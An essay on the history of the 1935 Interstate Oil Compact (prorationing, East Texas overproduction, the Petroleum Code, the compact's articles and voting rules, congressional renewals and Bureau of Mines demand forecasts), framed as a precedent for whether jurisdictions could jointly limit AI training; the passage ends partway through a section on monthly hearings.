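# The Interstate Oil Compact of 1935: how American states coordinated limits on oil output, and whether AI jurisdictions could do the same

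## Overproduction and the attempts to control it before 1935

The Interstate Oil Compact is a formal agreement that six American oil-producing states (Colorado, Illinois, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Texas) ratified in 1935. Under the Constitution, agreements between states may need the consent of Congress, which consented to this one on August 27, 1935. The compact stated that its purpose was not to fix prices, and it created the Interstate Oil Compact Commission, which could only make recommendations. For decades afterwards, the main producing states set monthly limits on their output, taking into account demand forecasts from the federal Bureau of Mines that no state had to follow. Historians have since argued over whether the states were conserving oil or running a cartel.

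Governments that wanted to jointly limit the training of the most capable AI models would face a similar problem, because a jurisdiction that limits training alone may only shift it to its neighbours. The oil states' experience bears on whether joint limits can last when no central authority enforces them. The states adopted a voluntary arrangement only after private agreements, state orders, the use of soldiers and a binding federal quota system had been tried.

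### The rule of capture

Oil sits in the pores of rock, typically with water below it and gas above it or dissolved in it. When a well reaches the rock, the pressure of the gas and water drives oil towards the well, across property lines. American courts dealt with this through the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. If a well drains oil from under a neighbour's land, the neighbour's remedy is to drill too.

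Suppose Adams and Baker own equal tracts above one oil pool (the figures here are invented). If both pump slowly, the pressure lasts and each recovers 400,000 barrels. If both pump fast, the pressure falls early, much of the oil stays trapped, and each recovers 250,000. If only Adams pumps fast, he draws in some of Baker's oil and recovers 450,000 barrels, while Baker recovers 150,000. Adams therefore gains by pumping fast whatever Baker does. He gets 450,000 barrels instead of 400,000 if Baker pumps slowly, and 250,000 instead of 150,000 if Baker pumps fast. The same is true for Baker, so both pump fast and recover 500,000 barrels in total instead of 800,000.

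Even operators who were willing to wait seldom could, because most companies leased the land they drilled, and courts held that the leases implied a duty to drill wells along the boundary to keep neighboring wells from draining the oil. A company that left the oil in the ground risked damages or the loss of its lease.

Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, model the same incentive in a way that also predicts who will resist a limit. In their model a firm that takes the market price *p* as given expands output until

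*p* = *C* + *S* × *Q* × *C′*

where *C* is the firm's average cost per barrel, *Q* the output of the whole field, *S* the firm's share of it, and *C′* the rise in the firm's average cost when it pumps one more barrel. The last term is the harm that the extra barrel does to the firm's own remaining production, by using up pressure. A firm with half the field bears a good deal of that harm and holds back. For a firm with a hundredth of the field the term almost vanishes, and it pumps until the price barely covers *C*. Small firms also depend more on oil drained from next door, so a limit on output costs them most.

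The losses were large, but nobody measured them well. The Federal Oil Conservation Board, a panel of four cabinet secretaries that President Coolidge set up in 1924, estimated that competitive pumping recovered 20 to 25 percent of a pool's oil and that controlled withdrawal could recover 85 to 90 percent. The upper estimate looks too high. In December 1931, some 60 geologists and engineers who had studied the East Texas field expected about 40 percent of its oil to be recovered. The waste of capital is easier to see. Libecap and Wiggins report that firms on the Hendrick field in West Texas drilled one well for every 10 acres, at $57,000 per well, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the reservoir quickly.

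The mechanism is different between states. Oklahoma's wells do not drain Texas, so a state that holds back keeps its oil in the ground but loses its market. If Oklahoma cuts its output by 100,000 barrels a day, refiners buy more from Texas and the price rises a little for every producer in the country, while Oklahoma alone gives up the sales, wages and taxes. Kansas had this problem after a state commission began sharing out the available market among producers in May 1931. In 1933 a Kansas witness told Congress that uncontrolled production elsewhere had undone the effort and taken the state's natural customers.

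### Allowables, waste and market demand

Producing states responded with prorationing, in which a state limits oil output below capacity and divides the permitted total among fields and wells. The amount that a well, a field or the whole state may produce in a given period is called its allowable, and oil produced above the allowable is called hot oil. The Railroad Commission administered prorationing in Texas, and the Corporation Commission did so in Oklahoma. California had only a law against wasting gas. In 1931 its legislature passed a bill to control crude output, but voters rejected it by four to one.

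A commission could justify a limit in two ways. It could limit output to prevent physical waste, meaning the loss of oil, gas, or the reservoir pressure needed to recover them. Or it could set the state total at the amount buyers were expected to take at about the current price, which is called market-demand prorationing. The first justification is about engineering, but the second is very close to being about price, and this difference troubled lawyers for years.

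Producers argued that low prices themselves caused physical waste. Roughly 300,000 of the country's wells were old "stripper" wells, most of which gave a barrel a day or less. In Ohio it cost about $2 to lift a barrel that sold in 1933 for 50 to 90 cents. Producers said that owners who could not cover their costs would plug such wells, salt water would flood the rock, and the remaining oil would be lost for good. The engineering is sound enough for some wells, but the argument also suited producers who wanted higher prices, and the witnesses who made it also asked Congress for minimum prices.

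### Oklahoma City and East Texas

The Oklahoma City field, which drillers opened in December 1928, was one of two discoveries that overwhelmed the early controls. It lay 6,400 feet down, wells cost $155,000 apiece, and a single company began with two thirds of the acreage, so the operators quickly agreed to limit drilling. Then the field spread under the city's small house lots, and dozens of small firms came in. The larger operators asked the state to enforce a limit, and output stayed at about 200,000 barrels a day or less until mid-1933, when the field could have produced more than 3 million. Output reached 324,000 barrels a day that August.

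Overproduction was much worse in East Texas. The discovery well began flowing on October 3, 1930, from only 3,592 feet, and a well of that depth cost about $26,000. Within a year the known field was some 35 miles long and had more than 2,200 wells. Output reached 738,035 barrels a day in August 1931 and peaked at 1,074,180 in May 1933, when all U.S. refineries together were processing about 2.4 million. Pressure at the bottom of the wells, at first above 1,600 pounds per square inch, had fallen below 900 in parts of the field by the spring of 1932.

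The average price of a standard Oklahoma grade of crude fell from $1.37 a barrel in 1929 to 63 cents in 1931. The price recovered somewhat in 1932 and opened 1933 at 69 cents, then dropped to 25 cents in early May. In East Texas, one large buyer posted a price of 10 cents that April. The Depression had also weakened demand, so East Texas does not explain the whole fall, but each surge in the field's output in 1931 and 1933 led to another round of price cuts across the middle of the country.

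The Railroad Commission began issuing orders for East Texas in April 1931, but producers ignored them or fought them in court. On August 17, 1931, Governor Ross Sterling sent in the state militia and shut the field. Governor William Murray of Oklahoma also used troops that summer. According to *Historical Transformations in the Oil Price Regime*, they closed 3,106 wells, and Murray declared that "the price of oil must go to $1 barrel". Officially, the soldiers were there to prevent waste. Texas closed the East Texas field under martial law again in December 1932.

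When the field reopened on September 5, 1931, each well was allowed to produce 225 barrels a day, regardless of the size of its tract. A firm could get a larger share by drilling another well, and for the next year and a half firms drilled about 110 a week. To hold down the field's total output, the commission had to keep cutting the limit per well, to 59 barrels by May 1932 and 37 by December. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels a day to costly pumping wells, so operators spent $3,500 per well to install pumps on wells that did not need them. A congressional committee later heard that the rules had helped to cause 23,000 unnecessary wells, which at $26,000 each comes to nearly $600 million.

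Libecap and Wiggins compared five oil fields to explain why some came under control and others did not. They measured the concentration of well ownership in each field as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | What controlled output |
|---|---|---|
| Yates, Texas | 1.9 | A private agreement within two months, with full compliance |
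| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | A private agreement at first, then state orders as small firms entered |
| Hendrick, Texas | 10.0 | State orders only |
| Seminole, Oklahoma | 14.0 | State orders only |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Nothing but troops in 1931 and the federal code in 1933 |

Five fields are a small sample, but neither of the obvious rival explanations, drilling cost and field size, matches the results. Yates and East Texas were the two cheapest fields to drill, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. The behaviour of individual firms also fits. Of more than 50 firms that sued the Railroad Commission over East Texas limits or broke them between 1931 and 1933, only one was among the field's 24 largest. Having few producers made restraint possible, which gave some hope for an agreement among states, because three of them, Texas, California and Oklahoma, produced about four fifths of the country's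 oil.

### Plans for joint action, 1929–1932

The oil companies were the first to try to limit output. In 1929 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main association, drew up a plan to hold national output at the 1928 level and asked the Federal Oil Conservation Board to approve it. An agreement among competitors to restrict output clearly risked violating the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law, and the Attorney General advised that the board had no power to grant an exemption. Time reported that Interior Secretary Ray Lyman Wilbur then proposed a way to avoid the problem. Each state would legalise a limit within its own borders, the states would join their limits in a compact, and Congress would ratify it, which would exempt the scheme from antitrust law. The state compact thus entered oil policy as a lawful substitute for a private output agreement, but the industry was not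 yet interested.

In April 1931, with oil flowing from East Texas, the Oil States Advisory Committee, representing the governors of ten producing states, brought a proposal to Washington, and the board endorsed it. The Department of the Interior's *The States Act for Oil Conservation* sets out how the ten-state compact would have worked. The compact's agencies would determine each year how much oil the country needed. They would then divide that amount, say a billion barrels for 1933, among the states using the best engineering and economic information they had. Each state would divide its share among its own fields and wells, a task the department called "not-over-easy", since some states could produce ten times their portion.

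A trial forecast already existed. A volunteer committee of economists working for the board had estimated that the country would need 461,434,000 barrels of crude between April and September 1931, and had suggested a division:

| State | Barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 162,641,000 | 35.25% |
| Oklahoma | 113,340,000 | 24.56% |
| California | 96,624,000 | 20.94% |
| All others | 88,829,000 | 19.25% |

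On September 11, 1931, the Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas commissions met the Advisory Committee in Oklahoma City and signed a one-page informal agreement that closely followed the board's forecast. It allotted Texas 902,000 barrels a day, Oklahoma 546,000 and Kansas 110,000. California, Wyoming, New Mexico and Colorado said they would adhere to it. The Department of the Interior, which had pressed for a compact since 1929, called this the first time in the industry's history that states had coordinated their output.

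The timing was favourable for a test, since troops had closed the East Texas field less than four weeks earlier and it had been open again for six days. Once the controls there broke down, the Texas figure no longer limited output, and in May 1933 the state produced almost 1.6 million barrels a day.

The Advisory Committee also wanted a permanent version with a federal element. It drafted what became the Thomas-McKeown bill, which would have authorised an interstate oil compact and created a Federal Interstate Oil Board that could only recommend quotas to the states. The bill failed after oil industry representatives withdrew their support.

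### The Petroleum Code, 1933–1935

In the spring of 1933 several governors gave up on state control. A conference in Washington that March asked for an immediate shutdown of the new high-output fields. President Roosevelt replied that he had no authority to order one and passed the request to the governors. According to the Independent Petroleum Association, none of them acted. No state would gain much by going first. On May 3 the governors of Oklahoma and Kansas asked for federal action. Two days later Governor Miriam Ferguson of Texas wrote to Roosevelt that illegal production in her state perhaps equalled legal production, and that the Railroad Commission had authorised nearly double the oil required. She thought compacts had merit but would come only after years of litigation, and she asked him to take charge of the industry for at least two years.

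In June 1933 Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act, which let industries draw up codes of fair competition that had the force of law once the President approved them. Under the Petroleum Code, economists at the Bureau of Mines used the expected demand for gasoline to estimate how much crude the country would need over the next month or two and how much should come from each state. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who administered the Code with a Planning and Coordination Committee drawn from the industry, set the state quotas. The state commissions still divided each quota among fields and wells. The states as such had no seat on the committee that planned their output.

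The federal government relied on its power over interstate commerce for enforcement. Section 9(c) of the Act allowed the President to ban the shipment of hot oil across state lines, and Roosevelt did so in July 1933. The ban addressed a weakness in state control, since a Texas official could fine a producer but could do little about a tank car once it had left for another state.

National output fell quickly, from about 2.8 million barrels a day in June 1933 to 2.3 million in December, and output in East Texas fell from 841,000 to 451,000. The Oklahoma grade that had sold for 25 cents in May was selling for $1 by the end of September. Some of the drop in output was seasonal, because people drove less in winter. Much of the price rise came before the Bureau of Mines made its first estimate, for October and November, so buyers may have been responding to the hot-oil ban and the expectation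 of quotas as much as to the quotas themselves.

Federal power did not end the cheating either. In September 1934 the Railroad Commission's auditor compared the oil leaving East Texas, adjusted for changes in storage, with the field's allowable. The allowable averaged 428,528 barrels a day, and producers had exceeded it by 53,554, or about an eighth. That month the commission sent the state's attorney general 71 reports of violations by 36 refining companies, about half of them for failing to file required reports. The excess was still far below the governor's estimate in the spring of 1933 that hot oil equaled legal output.

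The Supreme Court struck down the federal controls in two rulings in 1935. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, in January, it struck down section 9(c) because Congress had let the President decide whether to ban hot oil without giving him a standard for deciding. The bootleg trade revived. Within weeks, Congress passed a narrower ban, the Connally Hot Oil Act, and delegates from the oil states met in Dallas and agreed on the text of a compact. The quotas lasted until May, when the Court held in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* that the codes as a whole were unconstitutional, which left no federal official with the authority to set a state's oil quota.

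## What the compact said and what Congress consented to

### The negotiations, December 1934 to February 1935

The states negotiated the compact while the Petroleum Code was still in force. The lawyer Northcutt Ely recalled in *Future of State and Federal Oil Regulation* (1936) that strongly backed bills to make federal control permanent were then before Congress. On December 3, 1934, E. W. Marland, the governor-elect of Oklahoma and a former oilman, gathered representatives of eight oil states at his home in Ponca City. Governor Alf Landon of Kansas, governor-elect James Allred of Texas and four members of a House subcommittee attended. According to *Making a Difference* (2006), the official history of the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission, strong opposition to any federal control soon emerged. The group met again in January, and within a month California, New Mexico, Oklahoma and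 Texas had passed laws allowing them to join a compact.

The states still disagreed about what to do in place of federal control. Marland wanted the compact to cover "economic waste", meaning the loss of value as well as oil. According to Blakely Murphy, a member of the Commission's legal committee, Marland believed that government should limit output to get a fair price for crude. The Texas delegates refused. Murphy described them as "almost hysterical in their opposition to price control", because they thought it would end in federal control. They had some reason to fear this, since crude oil was sold across state lines and Congress had power over interstate commerce. If states openly managed the price, they would give Congress a reason to do so itself.

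The delegates met at the Adolphus Hotel in Dallas on February 15, 1935, and the press treated the meeting as a contest between the two governors. Warwick Downing of Colorado, who had worked for a compact since 1931, wrote the compromise. He told the delegates that they already agreed to confine the compact to physical waste and to protect the stripper wells. "The only difference among us is by what name we shall call the rose," he said. They adopted his report unanimously. The next day the four states that had passed enabling laws signed the compact, and delegates from Arkansas, Colorado, Illinois, Kansas and Michigan recommended it to their governors and legislatures.

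Producers had long argued that low prices destroyed stripper wells. If so, a state that held back its new, free-flowing wells to save the old ones was preventing physical waste, even though the price would rise as a result. Marland gave up the phrase "economic waste", but the agreed text still allowed much of what he wanted.

The wording of the price disclaimer almost certainly came from Texas. *Legislative Messages of Hon. James V. Allred, Governor of Texas 1935-1939* includes the message Allred sent to his legislature with the compact. In it, he said the compact complied with House Concurrent Resolution 26, which required states to prevent waste "without price fixing, the creation or perpetuation of monopoly or regimentation". Article V of the compact disclaims the same three things in nearly the same words. (In the 1930s, critics of government direction of business often called it "regimentation".)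 Allred also asked the legislature to hurry, because Congress was considering oil bills and he expected the states' actions to influence it.

### Why the compact contained no quotas

Under the ten-state plan of 1931, the compact's own agencies would have estimated national demand and divided it among the states. The Dallas text has no forecast, no quotas and no formula for setting them. The economist Gary Libecap (1989) writes in *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* that the states did not discuss price fixing openly in the compact because they feared violating federal antitrust law and because Texas feared losing control of its production.

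Time magazine explained that the federal government treated a deal between oilmen in different states to limit their joint output as a conspiracy in restraint of trade, although the states could lawfully reach the same result through a compact. The Sherman Act was aimed at private bargains between competitors. Producers who limit output because a state commission requires it under a statute are obeying the law and have made no such bargain.

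This was less settled than Time made it sound. The Supreme Court held only in 1943, in *Parker v. Brown*, a case about California raisins, that the Sherman Act did not apply to a state's own programme for restricting sales of a crop. Governors who signed a plan in 1935 to raise the national price of oil would have been testing the law themselves. Congress could have removed the doubt by approving such a plan, but the governors would have had to ask it to vote for more expensive gasoline.

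Libecap's second reason is that Texas expected the new Compact Commission to end up regulating its production if the compact included formal rules for matching the states' output to estimates of demand. Murphy wrote of federal control and Libecap writes of control by the other states, but in both accounts the Texans worried that the Railroad Commission would lose the power to set the Texas allowable.

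The states' fear of losing control explains more of the text than their fear of antitrust prosecution does. Antitrust law explains the disclaimer about prices, but not why the states gave the Compact Commission no power to issue orders even about leaking gas or flooded rock, where nobody could have accused them of fixing prices. That omission makes sense if Texas wanted no outside body to regulate its wells for any reason.

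### The eight articles

The U.S. Congress (1935) reprinted the compact in its resolution of consent, where the eight articles take up about two pages. Under Article I, the compact would take effect once Congress had consented and any three of Texas, Oklahoma, California, Kansas and New Mexico had ratified. Oklahoma, Kansas and New Mexico could have started it without California or Texas, the largest producer. All of the five except California ratified, as did Colorado and Illinois. Any other oil-producing state could join later.

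Article II gives the purpose as conserving oil and gas "by the prevention of physical waste thereof from any cause". The states put their actual duties in Articles III and IV. In Article III each state promised to pass laws "within a reasonable time", or keep the laws it had, to prevent six things:

- running an oil well with an inefficient gas-oil ratio, so that it brings up too much gas with each barrel and uses up the pressure early
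- letting water drown a layer of rock that could still produce oil or gas in paying quantities
- letting gas from a gas well escape or burn wastefully when this is avoidable
- creating unnecessary fire hazards
- drilling, equipping, placing or running wells in a way that causes physical waste or reduces the amount of oil finally recovered
- using the reservoir's energy inefficiently, excessively or improperly

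A state could meet all of these duties without limiting its total output. A rule on gas-oil ratios, for example, restricts only badly run wells. But "excessive" use of reservoir energy could also describe pumping too fast, and the states added that the list did not limit any state's authority. The compact therefore let states keep their market-demand laws without requiring other states to pass them.

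The duties changed little in practice. Most of the states already had such laws when they joined, as Senator Don Nickles of Oklahoma noted in a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Consenting to an Extension and Renewal of the Interstate Compact* (1982). He considered the creation of the Commission the main substantive provision.

Article IV deals with hot oil. Each state promised strict penalties for waste and a law denying "access to commerce" to oil produced in violation of its own valid conservation rules. The promise covered only a state's own rules, so Oklahoma did not promise to turn back oil produced illegally in Texas. The states depended on the federal Connally Act to stop hot oil once it had crossed a state line. Because the article covered only "valid" rules, producers could still argue in court that an order was unlawful, as they had been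 doing in East Texas since 1931.

In Article V the states declared that it was not the compact's purpose to authorise them to limit output "for the purpose of stabilizing or fixing the price thereof", to create or perpetuate monopoly, or to promote regimentation. The article did not forbid anything, so a state whose own law let it match output to demand could carry on without the compact's authorisation. The article also addressed only the purpose of a limit. The same limit might save reservoir pressure and raise the price, and officials who ordered it could truthfully give the pressure as their reason.

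Article VI created the Interstate Oil Compact Commission, with one representative from each state. Its job was to study conservation methods and report its findings to the states "for adoption or rejection". It could also recommend that the states coordinate their police powers, meaning their general authority to regulate for the public welfare, to recover as much oil as possible. The article gave it no inspectors, no right to demand production figures and no procedure for settling disputes. At a 1978 hearing of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power (*Interstate Oil Compact Commission*, 1978), its director said it had five staff and an annual budget of $200,000. The member states paid the whole budget, contributing from about $1,500 for New York to $25,000 for some others.

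Under Article VII, a state that broke the compact owed the others no money. The article covers only financial liability, so another state might conceivably have asked a court to order compliance. An order would have been little use, because Article VIII let any state withdraw on sixty days' notice. Article VIII also set the compact to expire on September 1, 1937, about two years after Congress consented.

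### How the Commission voted

The Commission needed two majorities to take any action. A majority of the member states had to vote in favour, with one vote each, and those states had to produce more than half of the members' total output. Output was measured as each state's average daily production in the previous calendar half-year, so a state that cut production more than the others lost voting weight.

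The quotas that three of the states accepted in September 1931 give a rough idea of the weights. Texas accepted 902,000 barrels a day, Oklahoma 546,000 and Kansas 110,000. Colorado, Illinois and New Mexico produced much less than Kansas. The table assumes that these last three together count for 60,000 barrels a day and that all six states are at the meeting.

| States in favour | Number of states (four needed) | Share of output (over 50% needed) | Result |
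|---|---|---|---|
| Texas alone | 1 | 56% | Fails |
| Every state except Texas | 5 | 44% | Fails |
| Texas, Oklahoma and Kansas | 3 | 96% | Fails |
| Texas, Colorado, Illinois and New Mexico | 4 | 59% | Passes |

On these figures, Texas could block any action but needed three other states to pass one. The assumption about the small producers hardly affects this, because they would have needed 246,000 barrels a day between them, more than twice the Kansas quota, to bring Texas below half. The 1931 quotas are only a stand-in for 1935 output, but they are more likely to understate Texas's weight than to overstate it, since Texas was producing far more than its quota by 1933.

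Texas had this veto only because California stayed out. The 1931 forecast implied about 528,000 barrels a day for California. Including that in the total would have lowered the Texas share to 42 percent, and Texas would have needed an ally to block a vote. Each later member reduced the weight of the others in the same way. The Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission counts 11 members by 1941 and 17 by 1945.

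The veto mattered less than a veto over binding quotas would have. Texas could block a potentially embarrassing Commission recommendation that it cut its output, but it would not have had to obey the recommendation anyway. Nor could it stop Oklahoma and Kansas from adopting a measure themselves.

### What Congress kept

Congress consented to the compact in a short joint resolution that President Roosevelt had recommended, and set aside a more controversial bill by Senator Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma. The first of the resolution's two sections gave consent and reprinted the compact. The second reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" the first, so Congress could withdraw its consent at any time. Congress did not appoint a federal member to the Commission, fund the Commission or require anyone to approve its recommendations.

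The power to withdraw consent gave Congress only limited control. If Congress had used it, the states would have lost the legal basis they had chosen for the compact and its Commission. But they set their allowables under their own laws, which would have stayed in force. To stop a state from limiting output, Congress would have had to pass a separate law under its power over commerce.

In 1955 Congress began requiring the Attorney General to report on the compact each year. The House Subcommittee on Communications and Power's *Interstate Compact on Oil and Gas* (1967) gives the wording of the requirement that Congress was then being asked to continue. The Attorney General had to report whether the states' activities "under the provisions of such compact" were consistent with Article V. That wording narrowed the question considerably, because a state that set its monthly allowable under its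 own statute was arguably not acting under the compact. The Attorney General could therefore find the compact's activities harmless, and did, regardless of how the allowables affected the price.

The House became suspicious in 1972, although the immediate issue was lobbying. Cannon's *Extension of the Interstate Compact to Conserve Oil and Gas* (1976), a White House file, gives the Attorney General's account. The Commission had been passing resolutions against cutting the oil depletion allowance, a tax deduction for producers. It had also opposed federal control of offshore production and changes to the oil import quotas, and urged higher prices for natural gas. A House committee thought these positions had little or nothing to do with physical waste.

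Richard Byrd, the Commission's general counsel, answered that "pricing is definitely a conservation tool", since the price affects how much oil producers can afford to recover. Byrd was using the words "physical waste thereof from any cause" to support a doctrine close to the one Marland had failed to get into the compact in 1935. The House was not persuaded. It renewed the consent but told the Attorney General to report also on whether the Commission's activities related directly to the purpose in Article II. The Commission kept passing similar resolutions, now prefaced with a statement that waste included the failure to find and develop the country's full petroleum resources.

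The Justice Department had little enthusiasm for the reports and asked Congress more than once to let it keep watch and report only when it saw a problem. The 1972 law had required only one report, by a set date. In 1976 Congress again required regular reports, now every two years, and added a one-time review of the Commission's advisory committees. According to the Commission's director, just under half of its standing committee members came from outside state government, and most of those came from the industry.

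The need to return to Congress had some effect inside the organisation. Byrd told the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power in 1978 that some draft resolutions strayed far from the compact's purpose, and that his best argument for rewriting or dropping them was that Congress would be reviewing the compact again. He was asking for open-ended consent at the time, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the value of renewals. But the Commission had passed the resolutions that the House objected to in 1972, so his argument cannot always have worked.

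### When the expiry date disappeared

The states themselves wrote the original expiry date into Article VIII. They agreed to a first renewal in New Orleans in May 1937, and the U.S. Congress, in *Consenting to an interstate oil compact to conserve oil and gas* (1937), approved two more years that August. Later terms were longer, and the Texas Legislature's *Natural Resources Code* still contains the form of an agreement to extend the compact for four years from September 1, 1947.

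By early 1967 Congress had renewed its consent nine times. That year the states asked for four more years, but the U.S. Congress, in *Public Law 90-185* (1967), gave them two. Congress was also taking longer to act, and it repeatedly let its consent lapse before renewing it with effect from the old expiry date:

| Consent ran out | Congress renewed it | Gap | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1963 | September 6, 1963 | 5 days | September 1, 1967 |
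| September 1, 1967 | December 11, 1967 | Over 3 months | September 1, 1969 |
| September 1, 1971 | June 30, 1972 | 10 months | September 1, 1974 |
| September 1, 1974 | October 14, 1976 | Over 25 months | December 31, 1978 |

By 1971 the states had tired of seeking periodic approval from Congress. The governors agreed to amend Article VIII, with effect from September 1, 1971, so that the compact would "continue in effect until Congress withdraws its consent". Congress refused open-ended consent and in 1972 consented for three years. In 1976 the resolution before the Senate again proposed open-ended consent, but a Senate committee replaced that wording with a date. In a 1981 statement to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, Governor Bruce King of New Mexico, then the Commission's chairman, wrote that he had been informed that no other compact received such periodic approval.

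Accounts differ on whether the compact became permanent in 1971, 1976 or 1979. According to the statutes, the states removed the expiry date from the compact's text with the 1971 amendment. The U.S. Congress reprinted the amended text in *Public Law 94-493* (1976), which may explain the 1976 date, but the same act limited its consent to the period ending December 31, 1978.

Congress did not make its consent permanent in 1979 either. In November 1981 Nickles told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the last consent had expired at the end of 1978. The committee was then considering a resolution to grant open-ended consent, backdated to January 1, 1979. That backdating is the most likely source of the third date. The date could also come from a Kansas law, *Further extension of compact to conserve oil and gas*, which extended the compact to September 1, 1979.

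By December 16, 1981, the committee's resolution had reached the stage of a written report, the U.S. Senate's *Consenting to an extension and renewal of the interstate compact* (1981). Whether it became law is uncertain. The charter printed with the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission's *IOGCC Bylaws* has the open-ended wording, but that does not show whether the resolution became law, because the states had adopted the wording themselves.

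The lapses made little practical difference. When Senator Wendell Ford asked at the 1981 hearing what the states would have to stop doing if Congress refused to renew its consent, Byrd did not name anything. The Commission had by then been operating without consent for almost three years. Byrd thought that the Constitution probably did not require consent for a compact of this kind, although the Justice Department and a House committee had taken the opposite view in 1972. He did see a procedural problem, because the compact's own text called for consent. The states would have to amend it, and most of them would have to ratify it again.

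## How federal demand forecasts became state production limits

The compact contained no quotas, so the states took their common figure from the Bureau of Mines. Every month the Bureau estimated how much crude oil the country would need and how much of it should come from each state. A state commission weighed that estimate against what oil buyers told it, set a total for the state, and divided that total among fields and wells.

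The Bureau's estimate for Texas in December 1933 is a good example, because the figures for each step of the calculation survive. The Petroleum Code was then in force, so the estimate was the basis for a federal quota. After 1935 the Bureau kept making such estimates, but the states were free to ignore them.

### From cars to barrels of crude

Edward Swanson, an economist who had chaired the volunteer committee behind the 1931 forecast, ran the Bureau's Petroleum Economics Division. His staff started with gasoline because they had found that refining enough crude to meet gasoline demand would also yield enough of the other products. They still checked the supply of fuel oil at the end.

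They estimated national demand for gasoline by multiplying the number of motor vehicles in use by the gasoline used per vehicle. To estimate the number of vehicles, they started with those in use at the beginning of the period, added the new registrations they expected, and subtracted the cars they expected owners to scrap. They based the scrapping estimate on registrations over the previous 13 years. They calculated use per vehicle by dividing all the gasoline consumed in the country, including gasoline used in other kinds of engine, by the number of vehicles. They then extended the trend in that figure since 1925 and adjusted it for business conditions.

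In late 1933 there were about 7 percent fewer vehicles than a year earlier, but each used slightly over 7 percent more gasoline, so total gasoline use had hardly changed. The staff expected it to be 28,242,000 barrels in December.

They next worked out which refineries would supply this gasoline. Gasoline-tax returns showed how much people bought in each of eight districts, and shipping records showed where each district got its supply. Once the staff knew how much gasoline the Texas refineries would have to make, they could calculate how much crude Texas would have to produce:

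*Q* = *G* / *y* − *F* + *L* + *X* − *R*

Here *Q* is the state's required output of crude, *G* the gasoline its refineries must make from crude, and *y* the fraction of a barrel of crude that they turn into gasoline. *F* is the foreign crude those refineries will use, and *L* is the state's crude that leaves for refineries in other districts. *X* is crude that producers export, burn as fuel or lose in handling, and *R* is crude that arrives from other states. For Texas in December 1933 the calculation went as follows:

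| Step | Barrels |
|---|---|
| Gasoline used in Texas (5.1% of the national total) | 1,440,000 |
| Plus gasoline for export and for storage | 598,000 |
| Minus motor fuel from miscellaneous sources | 113,000 |
| Plus gasoline for the East Coast and the Midwest | 5,702,000 |
| Minus gasoline extracted from natural gas and blended in | 431,000 |
| Gasoline to be made from crude (*G*) | 7,196,000 |
| Crude needed if 44% of each barrel becomes gasoline (*G* / *y*) | 16,355,000 |
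| Minus foreign crude (*F*) | 61,000 |
| Plus Texas crude for refineries in other districts (*L*) | 12,966,000 |
| Plus crude for export or direct use as fuel (*X*) | 801,000 |
| Minus crude from other states (*R*) | 2,533,000 |
| Required output of Texas crude (*Q*) | 27,528,000 |

This comes to 888,000 barrels a day over 31 days. That was close to the quota Texas had accepted in September 1931, but little more than half of what it had produced in May 1933.

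### How the Bureau divided the total among the states

Texans would use less than a fifth of the gasoline that the state was to supply. The Texas figure therefore depended mainly on how much refiners and drivers elsewhere would buy from Texas rather than from other states. The staff assumed that Texas would supply 84.57 percent of the domestic crude that refineries needed on the East Coast, 60.53 percent in Louisiana and Arkansas, and 3.13 percent in the district around Indiana and Illinois. They took these percentages from records of shipments in 1932 and 1933.

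Each state's share of the national total was thus roughly its share of refiners' recent purchases. The Bureau did not consider which state had the cheapest oil, the largest reserves or the greatest need for revenue. This made the division easier to defend, because an economist in Washington could point to shipping records instead of explaining why Oklahoma deserved less than Texas.

Over time, however, basing the percentages on shipping records rewarded the overproduction that the limits were supposed to prevent. Texas had produced a great deal of hot oil in 1932 and 1933, and the hot oil that reached refineries in other states presumably counted towards the Texas share. The staff also kept updating the percentages with the latest shipments, so a state that exceeded its figure and found buyers could expect a larger figure later, while a state that held back when others did not could expect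 a smaller one.

### From quota to advice in 1935

After the *Schechter* ruling, federal officials could no longer turn such estimates into quotas. The Bureau kept its economists and data, and now sent the estimates to the state commissions as information.

Ely and Libecap describe the Bureau's role in the new arrangement differently. Ely listed its "fact-finding forecasts" among the remaining federal roles, along with controlling hot oil and regulating imports. Libecap, in *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972*, writes that the Bureau divided its estimate of national demand among the states "as a form of quota", and that the figures reached the commissions in time to set the next month's output. Ely was describing the Bureau's legal position, while Libecap was describing how he thinks the states used its figures.

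The Bureau of Mines seems to have begun a new monthly series of demand forecasts almost as soon as the quotas ended. Its *Petroleum. Forecast of demand for crude oil, Feb. 1945* (1945) is number 116 in the series. Counting back one number per month puts the first issue in July 1935, two months after *Schechter*.

The series probably began in mid-1935, but the count behind that date could be slightly off. The Bureau of Mines' *Petroleum. Forecast of demand for crude oil, Jan.-June 1946* (1946) starts at number 126, when an unbroken count would have reached 127, so the Bureau must have skipped a month in 1945. If it also skipped a month before that, the series began earlier than July 1935.

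The end of the series is harder to date. The Bureau of Mines' *Forecast of market demand (consumption) for crude oil, monthly petroleum forecast* (1953) had reached number 216 by July 1953, which matches a monthly count from 1946. Libecap uses demand figures from the Bureau's yearbooks up to 1972, which suggests that the forecasts lasted into the early 1970s. But the Bureau could have calculated the yearbook figures afterwards, so they do not prove that it was still sending out monthly forecasts.

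The forecasters' data came from producers, pipeline companies, refineries, the American Petroleum Institute and the Compact Commission itself. Some of it was old by the time a commission could read it. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Survey of Available Statistics* (1939), an inventory made in 1937, the Bureau of Mines' full monthly statement came out 42 days after the month it covered. A state setting its March output in late February would have had a full statement only for December. The Petroleum Institute's weekly figures on production and stocks helped fill the gap.

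### Nominations, stocks and the monthly hearing

Before a state commission set the total for the coming month, the companies that bought crude in the state filed nominations stating how much they intended to buy. The commission then held a hearing to consider the nominations, the Bureau's forecast and the amount of oil in storage.

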